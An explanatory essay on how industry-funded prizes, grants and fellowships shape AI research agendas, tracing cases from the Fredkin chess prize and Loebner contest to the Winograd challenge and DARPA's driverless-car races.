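# How industry-funded prizes and awards shape AI research agendas

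## How prizes, grants and fellowships can change what researchers study

Industry-funded awards for artificial intelligence (AI) research are prizes, contests, grants, fellowships and honours funded by technology companies or by people who made fortunes in technology. They go back at least to a prize for computer chess in 1980. The companies that build the most capable general AI models now also fund outsiders who work on AI safety, meaning research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Awards reach people whom the sponsor does not employ, so they can affect a whole field's research agenda, meaning the questions its members work on and the methods they take seriously. Critics argue that sponsors have pulled academic research towards their own interests. Defenders reply that the awards bring useful results sooner. Both sides assume that awards change what researchers do, but a sponsor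 may simply pay people for work they had already planned.

### Who pays, and who carries the risk

A recognition prize, such as the Turing Award in computer science or a Nobel prize, rewards work already done. The researcher took the risk of failure years earlier, and the sponsor pays for a known success. An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever first meets a stated goal or scores best, and losing teams cover their own costs. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, lists among the advantages of such prizes that the sponsor pays only for success and the contestants take on the technical risk.

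Inducement prizes in AI usually come with a challenge, a contest with a set task, rules and a date. If researchers keep using the task, data and scoring rule to compare systems after the contest, they become a benchmark.

A grant sponsor pays before the work begins, based on a proposal, and loses the money if the project fails. The researcher risks the weeks spent on a proposal that may be rejected. A fellowship gives money, and often mentoring or access, to a person rather than a project. The sponsor again carries the financial risk, while the fellow risks some months of their career. Some companies give compute credits, which are free use of their models or computers, instead of cash. The company then risks only computing time, and someone else has to pay the researcher's salary whether or not the experiments work.

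Money counts as industry funding if it comes from a company's budget, a fortune made in technology, or a fund that mixes either with public or charitable money. These funders can have different motives. A company has products that research might help or discredit. A founder who gives through a foundation may have no such interest, or may still hold most of that fortune in the company's shares. Government contests can also combine public and company money. The Congressional Research Service explains that since 2017, US law has expressly let federal agencies accept money from for-profit companies for prizes and for the cost of running them. A contest funded only by a government is a useful comparison, even if companies enter it and later use the results.

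### The channels of influence

Cash pays for salaries, equipment and time, but how far it steers research depends on who picks the question. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, distinguish between open calls, in which scientists propose their own questions and methods, and directed calls, in which the funder sets the topic. In an open call, a sponsor can still steer research through its choice of winners, but only if someone proposes the work it wants.

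Data and compute (computer time for training and running models) affect which projects a researcher can afford. A free collection of labelled street scenes makes it easier to write papers about street scenes. Compute credits also tie the work to the sponsor's models or machines, because the researcher cannot spend them elsewhere. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives fellows in its safety research programme about $15,000 a month for compute.

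A contest's scoring rule can affect research long after the prize money has gone. The organisers have to reduce a broad aim, such as understanding images, to a number they can use to pick a winner. White House officials in the Obama administration saw this as a benefit of prizes. They wrote, in guidance summarised by the Congressional Research Service, that a contest's measures could become "defining tools and standards" for a field. Researchers who never entered the contest can then use the same measure to report their own results. Work on things the score leaves out, such as running cost, may become harder to publish.

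The Congressional Research Service noted in *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* that some experts rate recognition and publicity above the prize money. Challenge Works, which has designed and run more than 100 prizes, describes a win as a seal of quality that helps a team find investors and later work. Recognition prizes influence research almost entirely through prestige. They come too late to pay for the winning work, but younger researchers can see what kind of work wins.

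Access to the sponsor's systems matters most when a company keeps its models private. Outside researchers need the company's permission to test an unreleased model or examine the inner workings of a closed one, and the company can grant it for some research questions and refuse it for others.

Fellowships can also influence what researchers study by offering a route to a job. Over 35% of past fellows in the Anthropic programme later joined the company full-time. Its staff pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with their mentors over four months. A fellow who hopes for a job offer has good reason to pick a question the mentor cares about, regardless of what the formal terms allow.

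Researchers also value their independence, which weakens these inducements. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) examined pay at companies that let their scientists publish and pursue individual research agendas. One force in his account is a "preference effect", which lowers wages there because scientists will accept less money in return for the freedom. A sponsor who wants a researcher to give up a chosen question has to offer more than that freedom is worth to the researcher.

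### The entrant's calculation

For a team deciding whether to enter a contest, the channels come together in one comparison. Entering pays if:

(chance of winning × prize) + side benefits > cost of entering + value of the work given up

If 50 equally good teams compete for a $1 million prize, each has a 2% chance of winning, so entering is worth $20,000 on average. If each team could instead get a guaranteed $100,000 grant for other work that costs about the same to do, entering would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits worth at least $80,000. The prize's expected payout would match the grant only if the number of teams fell to ten or the sponsor raised the prize to $5 million. Even then, nine in ten teams in the first case and 49 in 50 in the second would get nothing, and a laboratory with salaries to pay may be unable to take that risk.

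Reputation often decides whether a contest is worth entering, because teams can gain it without winning. Suppose a top-ten place leads to better jobs for a team's members, worth an extra $400,000 in total over the following years. A one-in-five chance of such a place is then worth $80,000, which closes the gap. The same contest can therefore make sense for students, who need to get noticed, but seem like a waste of time to a well-known professor.

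Prizes appeal to sponsors because they can attract work worth more than the prize money. If 50 teams each do $100,000 worth of work, a $1 million prize has attracted $5 million of effort. Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight spent over $100 million, according to Challenge Works. Much of the effort that prizes attract may be duplicated, though. Challenge Works also summarises a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, in which rival teams can repeat each other's work, keep their intermediate findings secret and together spend more than the solution is worth.

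A team's decision to compete depends as much on what it would have to build and give up as on the size of the prize. A team whose existing system nearly does the task has little to build and little to give up. The National Research Council concluded in *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) that a prize can be smaller when the goal is close to contestants' existing abilities and to a market, but must be larger when the goal is remote. A modest prize will mostly attract teams that can already nearly do the task.

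### The price of a change of direction

Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to attract researchers whose work is further from a topic, though in medicine and not in AI. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Besides its open competitions, the NIH issued directed calls that set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as paediatric brain tumours. Scientists could either move towards the topic or carry on as before.

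Myers paired scientists with funding calls, producing about 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. He scored how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that matches topics and gives more weight to rare ones. He then estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the amount of money offered. The ratio of the two effects gives the cost of a change in direction, which is the extra money needed to keep a scientist equally likely to apply when a call is less similar to their earlier work.

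Competition complicates the estimate because a scientist's decision to apply depends partly on how many others seem likely to apply, and the records contain only the number who did. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the features of the call and its similarity to their work. He summed these chances to get the expected number of competitors for each call, then added that number to the model.

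Similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. Expected funding had to rise fourfold to make up for a topic one standard deviation further from that work, which is a modest distance. Myers gives the example of a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The likely next projects are a dengue vaccine trial in the same animals (one standard deviation closer than average), a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV (average), and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses (one standard deviation further away). The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of such a move at an extra $1 million a year. In a later summary for general readers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in research, more than any of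 the NIH's common grants provides. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These prices would probably be different in AI. Biomedical scientists own instruments that cost over $100,000 apiece, whereas a machine-learning researcher who switches benchmarks may need little more than new code and data. NIH staff also told Myers that they use directed calls to fill areas where the agency had no active grants, so part of the price may reflect the topics' unpopularity rather than the effort of moving. A company that offers a prize on a fashionable problem should attract entrants for less money. Researchers already working on similar topics still seem likely to move first, and those working on distant topics only for a great deal of money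 or some other reward.

Losing funding can also change what researchers study. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) follows scientists in the United States who had worked with Chinese colleagues and then found funding harder to get. They tended to change topics, and those who stayed closest to their old work lost the most funding. An industry grant may therefore influence researchers who have just lost public funding more than those with secure support.

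### Did topics shift, did the award cause it, and was it good?

These three questions can have different answers, though people who say that an award changed a field often treat them as one. Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study is an example. It compared the wording of 21 directed calls, which the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018, with what scientists published before and after each call. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than similar scientists who had not applied. But winners moved no faster than losers, so the grant money itself made no detectable difference to direction.

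One explanation is that writing a proposal gives applicants ideas and collaborators, which they keep even if they lose. Another is that applicants were already moving toward the topic. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with comparable non-applicants to reduce this second possibility, but matching on past publications cannot account for plans that scientists have not yet published. Myers, by contrast, found that winners of NIH grants published work closer to the call than losers did. He compared proposals of equal quality whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. The effect faded after four to five years. A grant can redirect research, but neither study gives much reason to expect a lasting change from a single award.

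Both studies are attempts to work out what researchers would have done without the award, known as the counterfactual. For example, a rejected applicant may do the project anyway with other money. The counterfactual is harder to establish for prizes, because anyone may enter and there are no rejected proposals to compare with. Challenge Works, which has an interest in promoting prizes, concedes that only a few studies have tested convincingly whether the innovation would have happened anyway, though those few point to positive effects.

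A selection effect occurs when sponsors appear to influence researchers because they chose people who already agreed with them. If a company gives fellowships to ten students who have written about the inner workings of language models, and all of them still study the subject five years later, the company may have changed the field without changing anyone's mind. Some of the ten might otherwise have run out of money and left research, as students with other interests and no sponsor did. Checking only whether individuals switched topics would miss this effect.

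Whether a shift was good depends on what the field gained and what it gave up. Agenda capture is a shift of a field's questions towards a sponsor's interests and away from questions it would otherwise have pursued. For example, a seller of face-recognition software might fund prizes for accuracy, leading researchers who would have studied wrongful arrests to work on accuracy instead. Acceleration is earlier or more progress on a question that people other than the sponsor also value, as when a company's prize leads to a reliable flood forecast three years sooner. The expense of directing research also matters. Myers found that directed calls at the NIH drew scientists who were more productive, which may have outweighed the extra expense.

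A single award can speed up useful research and also draw researchers away from other topics. A speech recognition contest, for example, might give deaf people good captions two years sooner but draw linguists away from languages in which no company sells anything. To judge that tradeoff, someone would have to estimate the value of the research those linguists would otherwise have done.

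## Private prizes for chess and conversation, 1980 to 2016

Computer chess is a good early test of whether a prize can redirect research, because programmers had been holding tournaments for a decade before anyone offered a large prize. In 1980 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had made a fortune in technology, endowed the Fredkin Prize at Carnegie Mellon University to encourage work towards a champion-level program. It had three tiers: $5,000 for the first program to play at master level, $10,000 for the first to play at about grandmaster level, and $100,000 for the first to beat the reigning world champion.

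Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won the $5,000 with Belle, a machine built around special chess circuits. The Computer History Museum's *Thompson and Condon receiving Fredkin prize* (1983) is a photograph of the ceremony. The second tier went to Deep Thought, which Feng-hsiung Hsu and fellow students had built at Carnegie Mellon itself. Hsu (1988), in *Deep Thought claiming Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, reported that it had performed above a rating of 2500 for 25 consecutive games. IBM later hired Hsu and some of his colleagues, and in May 1997 their new machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane split the $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

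### Why tournaments favoured brute force

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to choose a chess move. A "Type A" program looks at every legal move to a certain depth, while a "Type B" program looks only at the moves that seem promising, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type B, but according to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Shannon worked out only Type A in detail.

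Type A programs use a procedure called minimax. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, up to a depth limit. It scores each final position, mostly by counting pieces (a pawn is worth 1 point, a rook 5 and a queen 9), then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's two replies lead to scores of +3 and −5 for White. After the second, they lead to +1 and 0. Black would choose −5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so White should play the second move.

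The difficulty is the number of positions. With an average of 38 legal moves a turn, looking two moves ahead (one by each side) means scoring 1,444 positions, and looking four ahead means about 2.1 million. A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning removes many of these without changing the answer. If White has already found a move worth 0, and one of Black's replies to a second move gives −5, the program can ignore the other replies to that second move. Even so, search depth depends mainly on the computer's speed, so a team with a faster machine got a stronger player without needing a new idea.

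Selective programs were riskier, because they sometimes threw away the best move. Early versions of Northwestern University's Chess, the dominant program of the 1970s, were selective and won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. But David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the program, had grown unhappy with the part that picked plausible moves. In 1973 they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", according to a passage quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. The rewritten program won that year's championship within months, with little testing or tuning.

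In 1980 Belle beat the program Chaos in a playoff for the world computer chess title. The computer scientist Tony Marsland, in a book with a preface by Thompson (1990), called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than made up for a lack of chess knowledge. Many AI researchers had found that hard to believe. By 1997 Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and could evaluate 200 million positions a second.

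### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that the field had neglected science in pursuit of these victories. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI in 1965, after the fruit fly that geneticists used in much of their early work. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

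In his complaint, McCarthy named three things that human chess players do and that he expected programs to need for harder problems. People consider only some of the possible moves. They recognise that a move which failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one, an idea that an early Soviet program had used and later programs dropped. They also divide the board into regions, analyse each one and then consider how the regions affect one another. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. He argued that a person would play it almost as well as the normal game, while a program that treated the board as a whole could not search deeply.

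McCarthy wanted to keep the tournaments but change the rules so that computing power no longer decided them, for example by limiting programs to one second a move on a single model of personal computer. A sponsor could have adopted that rule at little cost. The Fredkin Prize had no such limit, and its top tier rewarded a win over the champion however the program achieved it.

He also suspected that big companies found it easier to justify chess as publicity than as a research tool. The 1997 match fits that suspicion. Business Standard put IBM's spending on it at about $5 million, 50 times the top Fredkin award, and IBM's own team won the $700,000 winner's purse. IBM planned a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match. This is good evidence of why IBM staged the event so lavishly, but weaker evidence of why it had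 hired the team years earlier.

Ensmenger, a historian of computing, agrees with McCarthy that tournament chess drew researchers away from more general ideas, and he writes that the Fredkin Prize "would only accelerate this narrow focus". He offers no evidence that the prize had this effect, and the rest of his history suggests that other causes mattered more. Chess had a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games and a numerical rating system. Programmers could measure an improvement within weeks, while researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable measure. By Ensmenger's account, competitors had almost completely abandoned the selective approach in the early 1970s. McCarthy dated the change to about 1969 and the Northwestern programmers dated it to 1973, but all of these dates are well before Fredkin offered any money.

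The cash was also small for 17 years of work, and at least one winner remembers a different motive. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, Hsu recalls seeing a fast chess machine as a student and wondering what would happen if it were 1,000 times faster. People can misremember their motives, but his account is plausible for a graduate student with a hardware idea. The fund may have had more influence by supporting the tournament circuit. In the prize's early years, the Star Tribune reported that the fund's interest paid for other computer chess prizes and competitions. At the time, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Hans Berliner guessed that a program would win the top award by about 1990.

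Chess programmers disagreed about whether competition had helped their research. In a 1991 panel published as *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), Jonathan Schaeffer complained that because faster programs got better results, people were encouraged to make a program's move generator 10% faster instead of spending years on programs that learn. Marsland argued that twenty years of championships had worked as a long series of experiments and had identified which methods were effective. He wanted researchers in theorem proving and translation to compete in the same way.

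Hsu told the panel that strong human players had repeatedly adjusted how Deep Thought scored positions, without significant improvement and sometimes with worse results. This complicates McCarthy's argument, because if expert knowledge made the program weaker, programmers had a scientific as well as a competitive reason to rely on search. Schaeffer had predicted that conventional methods would fall short of the world champion "for a long time to come", but Deep Blue won six years later. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan credits the effort to build a champion-level program with advances ranging from heuristic search to massive parallelism (splitting a computation among many processors).

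It is also unclear how much the chess programmers influenced the rest of AI. Schaeffer said that computer chess had become a separate field, of little interest to other AI researchers, and another panellist, David Wilkins, remarked on how little funding it had. A contest that mainly attracts specialists can narrow their work without changing what other researchers study. Ensmenger's claim that chess dominated the agenda of AI is more convincing for the 1970s than for the years when the prize was on offer.

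Several of the critics hoped that the Asian board game Go would do better than chess, because it has too many possible moves for exhaustive search. Thompson, the first winner of Fredkin's money, was among them, and in his 1990 preface he hoped that Go would become the *Drosophila* of AI "where chess has failed". In 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. It combined search with neural networks that had learned which moves were worth considering, so McCarthy was right that a Go program would have to be selective. He had also thought it absolutely necessary for the program to divide the board into regions, but AlphaGo's developers did not have to program it to do so.

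### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for a program that could pass the test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. In this test, a judge converses by text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Loebner required only that the organisers hold a contest every year and give an award each time. His prize is a comparison case rather than an example of industry funding, because he was not a technology investor.

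The computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee at the first contest, at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, and became its best-known critic. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) describes how the organisers made the test easier because they knew no program could pass the real one. Each program or person could talk about only one topic, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing.

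Ten judges were supposed to talk to six programs and four people, but rented equipment failed, so only two people took part and each conversation lasted about seven minutes instead of 15. The judges ranked all eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people. The $1,500 prize would go to the program with the best average rank, regardless of where the judges drew the line.

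Both people finished ahead of every program on average. The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges classified it as human. It used methods similar to those of Eliza, a 1960s program that picked out keywords and turned a user's statements into questions. When one judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, Weintraub's program produced a stock remark about the weather, then repeated part of the judge's message as a question with the pronouns swapped.

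Weintraub's choice of topic made these failures look deliberate, because an irrelevant answer could pass as whimsy. The same answer would have given away a program that claimed to know about wine. Shieber compared this to Parry, a program that Kenneth Colby had written to imitate a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists could not tell its transcripts from those of real patients, perhaps because they expected such patients to be unresponsive.

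The rule against trickery also protected the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, but the rules forbade this. The equipment failure may also have added a mistake or two. The judges knew that at least two of the contestants were people, so a judge who mistook one of the two for a computer had to label a computer as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, said there were two such cases. Even without them, several judges would have been fooled.

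### The case against Loebner's prize

Shieber accepted for the sake of argument that Turing's test was a good test of intelligence, but objected to using it for a prize. He compared Loebner's contest with the Kremer Prize, which the industrialist Henry Kremer established in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a figure-of-eight course. Nobody was then actively trying to build one, and the necessary science already existed. A team led by Paul MacCready won the prize in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber concluded that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a goal just beyond what people can do.

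Shieber argued that Loebner's prize failed in two ways. Its stated purpose was to advance the understanding of complex human behaviour, but limiting the topic and the questions removed the point of Turing's test, which was that a judge could ask about anything. The full test, however, was much too hard. To show why the difficulty mattered, Shieber imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner wore springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone built bigger springs. After 25 years, the organisers announced that human flight had made little progress, although scientists had meanwhile learned a great deal about anatomy and the flight of birds.

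After the 1991 contest, Epstein told an audience that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years" in AI. But nearly all the entrants were amateurs, so their programs revealed little about the state of research. Only three programs entered in 1992, and Weintraub won again with the same approach, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

Loebner had said that people were discussing the Turing test but that "nobody was doing anything about it". In his published reply to Shieber, he argued that the 1991 event was justified as the first formal trial of the test. The trial did show how easily untrained judges could be fooled under those rules. It did much less to encourage research. Shieber reported that many AI researchers stayed away because they thought time spent on winning the prize was "not time spent furthering the field".

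Shieber wanted to replace the contest with an occasional award for particular discoveries, chosen by experts. Fredkin's foundation had already endowed a similar prize in 1983, the Leibniz award, which offered $100,000 for the first major mathematical theorem proved with essential help from a computer. A committee would decide whether a theorem qualified, and it could give smaller awards for promising work in the meantime. Such a prize is harder to win with a trick, but it depends on the committee's taste. Shieber recognised that the judges might simply reward conventional ideas, and suggested including thinkers from neighbouring fields.

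### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Shieber's 2016 paper *Principles for Designing an AI Competition* set out five conditions for an inducement prize. Organisers should give awards only occasionally, when someone has earned one, and should keep some flexibility in making them. Results should be transparent, so that outsiders can scrutinise them. Entrants should have to meet an absolute standard and not merely beat one another, and the goal should be difficult but within reach. Loebner's competition failed three of these conditions, because it gave a prize every year, awarded it to the best entry regardless of any absolute standard, and set a goal for its $100,000 prize that was out of reach.

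In 2014 Nuance, a company that sold speech recognition software, offered $25,000 for a program that matched human performance on a set of questions called Winograd schemas. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test. Each asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. People answer easily because they know how objects fit inside one another. Levesque expected that a program would need similar knowledge, since the two sentences differ by one word and simple word counts should give little help.

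The contest avoided the weaknesses that Weintraub had exploited. Each question had a correct answer, so a program could not gain by changing the subject or making jokes. Nuance did not have to pay the best entrant if nobody reached the organisers' 90% standard. A fixed pass mark leaves judges little discretion, which makes flexibility harder to assess.

At first, it seemed doubtful that the goal was reasonable. Only four contestants took part in the challenge in New York in July 2016. The best program answered 58% of the first-round questions correctly, while guessing would have scored about 45%. The organisers cancelled the second round, and Nuance later withdrew the prize without paying it.

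Language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict words, reached the standard three years later. In 2018 Trinh and Le, two researchers at Google, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had a model calculate which version was more probable. This method scored about 64% on a standard collection of 273 schemas. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, further trained a stronger model on some 40,000 similar questions written by paid online contributors, and it scored 90%.

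The prize contributed little to this, since the methods came from general work on language models and Nuance was no longer offering the money. The questions were more useful than the prize because researchers kept using them as a benchmark. Several of the challenge's organisers later argued that a high score did not demonstrate the common sense they had hoped to test. Shieber had warned of this in 1994, writing that any test narrow enough for existing technology would also be narrow enough for engineering tricks. He cited government-sponsored contests in which entrants had moved towards spotting keywords. The sponsors of later prizes for reasoning faced the same problem.

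### Why chess attracted specialists and Loebner did not

Fredkin and Loebner both offered a top prize of $100,000, but chess specialists pursued Fredkin's while academic AI researchers mostly ignored Loebner's. Because the sums were equal, the burden of entering is a better explanation than the money. A chess programmer could compete for Fredkin's prize with an existing program, enter tournaments that were already taking place, and gain a better rating even without winning. The prize's lower tiers also rewarded partial progress. A language researcher who entered Loebner's contest would have had to set aside a research system and write a program that made jokes or imitated typing errors, and winning might even have harmed the researcher's reputation.

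Respected academics backed the Winograd challenge, but it drew only four contestants. Their support was evidently not enough when the prize was modest and the pass mark was far above what anyone could achieve. These are only three contests, and they differed in many other ways, but they fit the pattern Myers found in medicine, where researchers mostly applied for funding for topics close to their existing work.

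Computers eventually managed the kind of conversation Loebner wanted. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing tests in which judges spent five minutes talking to a person and a program at once. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. OpenAI had not built the model to win Loebner's prize, and the contest had already ended.

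## Driverless car races and XPRIZE contests, 1996 to 2021

Large inducement prizes were still unusual when Fredkin and Loebner offered theirs. The consultancy McKinsey found that, among 219 prizes worth at least $100,000, inducement prizes made up 3% of the prize money before 1991 but 78% by 2007. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) cites these figures in a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Many of the newer prizes copied a contest for private spaceflight.

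### The Ansari prize

The American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and a group of donors announced the X Prize Foundation, now called XPRIZE, in 1996. They offered $10 million to the first non-governmental team to send a three-person vehicle to an altitude of at least 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ansari X Prize, SpaceX* attributes the money to gifts from the Ansari family, who had made their fortune in telecommunications.

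According to Wikipedia's *Ansari X PRIZE*, the foundation funded the $10 million purse through a "hole-in-one" insurance policy, so it did not need to have the full amount in the bank. Golf clubs buy these policies when they offer a car for a hole in one. The club pays a small premium, and the insurer pays for the car if someone succeeds. Diamandis's insurer was in effect betting against the teams, and the funding was secure only until 1 January 2005. SpaceShipOne, a rocket plane designed by Burt Rutan and paid for by Paul Allen, made the winning flight on 4 October 2004.

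The 26 teams together spent over $100 million, a figure that Scientific American's *SciAm 50* also gives. That was ten times the purse. The Rethink Priorities review also includes an estimate of $400 million, or 40 times the purse. The lower figure is easier to believe because Allen spent about $25 million, so a total of $400 million would mean that the other 25 teams spent an average of $15 million each, although none of them flew a person into space. Diamandis, who wanted a tenth of all research grants to be awarded as prizes, cites the full range, 10 to 40 times the purse, when he argues for them.

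Allen spent more than twice what he could win, so the prize money alone cannot explain why he entered. He was rich enough to pay for a place in history, and few research fields attract such sponsors. Behar (2012) reported that many people credited the prize with "single-handedly hatching" the commercial space industry. But Elon Musk had founded SpaceX in 2002 with no plan to enter, and the company grew largely on NASA contracts. Virgin Galactic, which licensed SpaceShipOne's technology, did not fly its first commercial passengers until 2023.

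### Three races for driverless vehicles

In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began planning a similar contest for driverless vehicles. Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA held three races, with these results:

| Race | Course | Prize money | Finalists | Finishers |
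|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million, unclaimed | 15 | 0 |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | 23 | 5 |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets | $3.5 million, shared by three teams | 11 | 6 |

In the desert races, DARPA offered the prize money to the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours without human help. Teams in the first race could not use federal money, because DARPA wanted people who did not normally work for the military. DARPA also stated in its *Rules* that no government contract would follow.

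The best vehicle in 2004, Sandstorm from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went 7.4 miles before it left the road in the mountains and got stuck on a bank of earth. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) says that one of the other vehicles flipped over at its first sharp turn, one became tangled in wire, one stopped behind a football-sized rock, and a high school team's entry hit a wall in the starting area. DARPA still called the event a success, citing the publicity and the more than 200 people who wrote in within three weeks about the next race.

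Nineteen months later, four vehicles finished within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in just under seven hours. Two Carnegie Mellon vehicles came second and third, the faster one about 11 minutes behind Stanley, and an entry from the Gray Insurance Company in Louisiana came fourth. TerraMax, a large truck built by the military supplier Oshkosh, also completed the course but needed a second day. All but one of the 23 vehicles got further than Sandstorm had in 2004, according to DARPA (2006). Running the 2005 race cost about $7.8 million on top of the $2 million prize, which made the prize about a fifth of the total cost.

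In 2007, DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions among other traffic. About 150 officials judged them using the California driver's handbook, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Carnegie Mellon's Boss won $2 million, Stanford's Junior $1 million and Virginia Tech's Odin $500,000. DARPA says Boss crossed the line first, while MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) says Junior did. Finishing first did not guarantee a win, because the judges also considered how well each vehicle had driven.

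Companies were involved from the start. Stanford's main supporters in 2005 were Volkswagen's American electronics laboratory, the investment firm Mohr Davidow Ventures, the drinks company Red Bull and Android, then a small phone software company. Volkswagen staff led the work on the vehicle itself, and Intel supplied computers and researchers. General Motors sponsored Carnegie Mellon. Tweney reported in *Eyes on the Prize* that Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, put the project's cost at about $500,000. The team had about 50 members, so that figure probably leaves out most of their time.

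### How Stanley found the road

DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course, so Stanford bought a good vehicle and worked mainly on software. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 points marking the route across the desert. This left the vehicles to find the drivable part of a corridor 3 to 30 metres wide and avoid any obstacles in it.

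Stanley had five lasers on its roof, tilted to scan the ground ahead. Its software divided the ground into a grid. The simplest version marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby laser readings differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. This worked badly because the car pitched and rolled. If the software was wrong about the car's tilt by half a degree, a point 30 metres away would appear about 26 centimetres too high or too low, and flat ground could be marked as an obstacle. In tests, this version mistook 12.6% of safe ground for obstacles (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006).

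The team noticed that the false obstacles came mainly from pairs of readings taken at different times. If two readings a few thousandths of a second apart differ by 20 centimetres in height, there is probably a rock, but over a full second the error in the estimated tilt may have changed. The new software treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance that grew in proportion to the time between the readings. It marked an obstacle only when the probability of a real height difference passed a set threshold.

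The team set the thresholds by having a person drive the car over clear ground. The software labeled the strip under the car as safe and the strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the thresholds to fit those labels. Many of the side strips were also flat, but the rough labels were good enough and saved the team from marking images by hand. On separate test data, the share of safe ground mistaken for obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of the side strips marked as obstacles fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%.

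The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 miles an hour, though the team thought the car would need to reach 35. A camera could see further, but the colour of a desert road changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. Stanley's software learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be flat, then looked for the same colours in the camera image, up to about 70 metres away. When the car drove from pavement onto grass during a trial, the software adapted in less than a second. The camera never steered the car, but if it could not see 40 metres of clear road, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on the lasers.

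Stanley combined its other sensors in a similar way. A statistical filter merged satellite positioning, motion-sensor and wheel-speed data 100 times a second, giving more weight to whichever was most reliable at that moment. The filter could track the car's position through two minutes without a satellite signal, usually to within centimetres.

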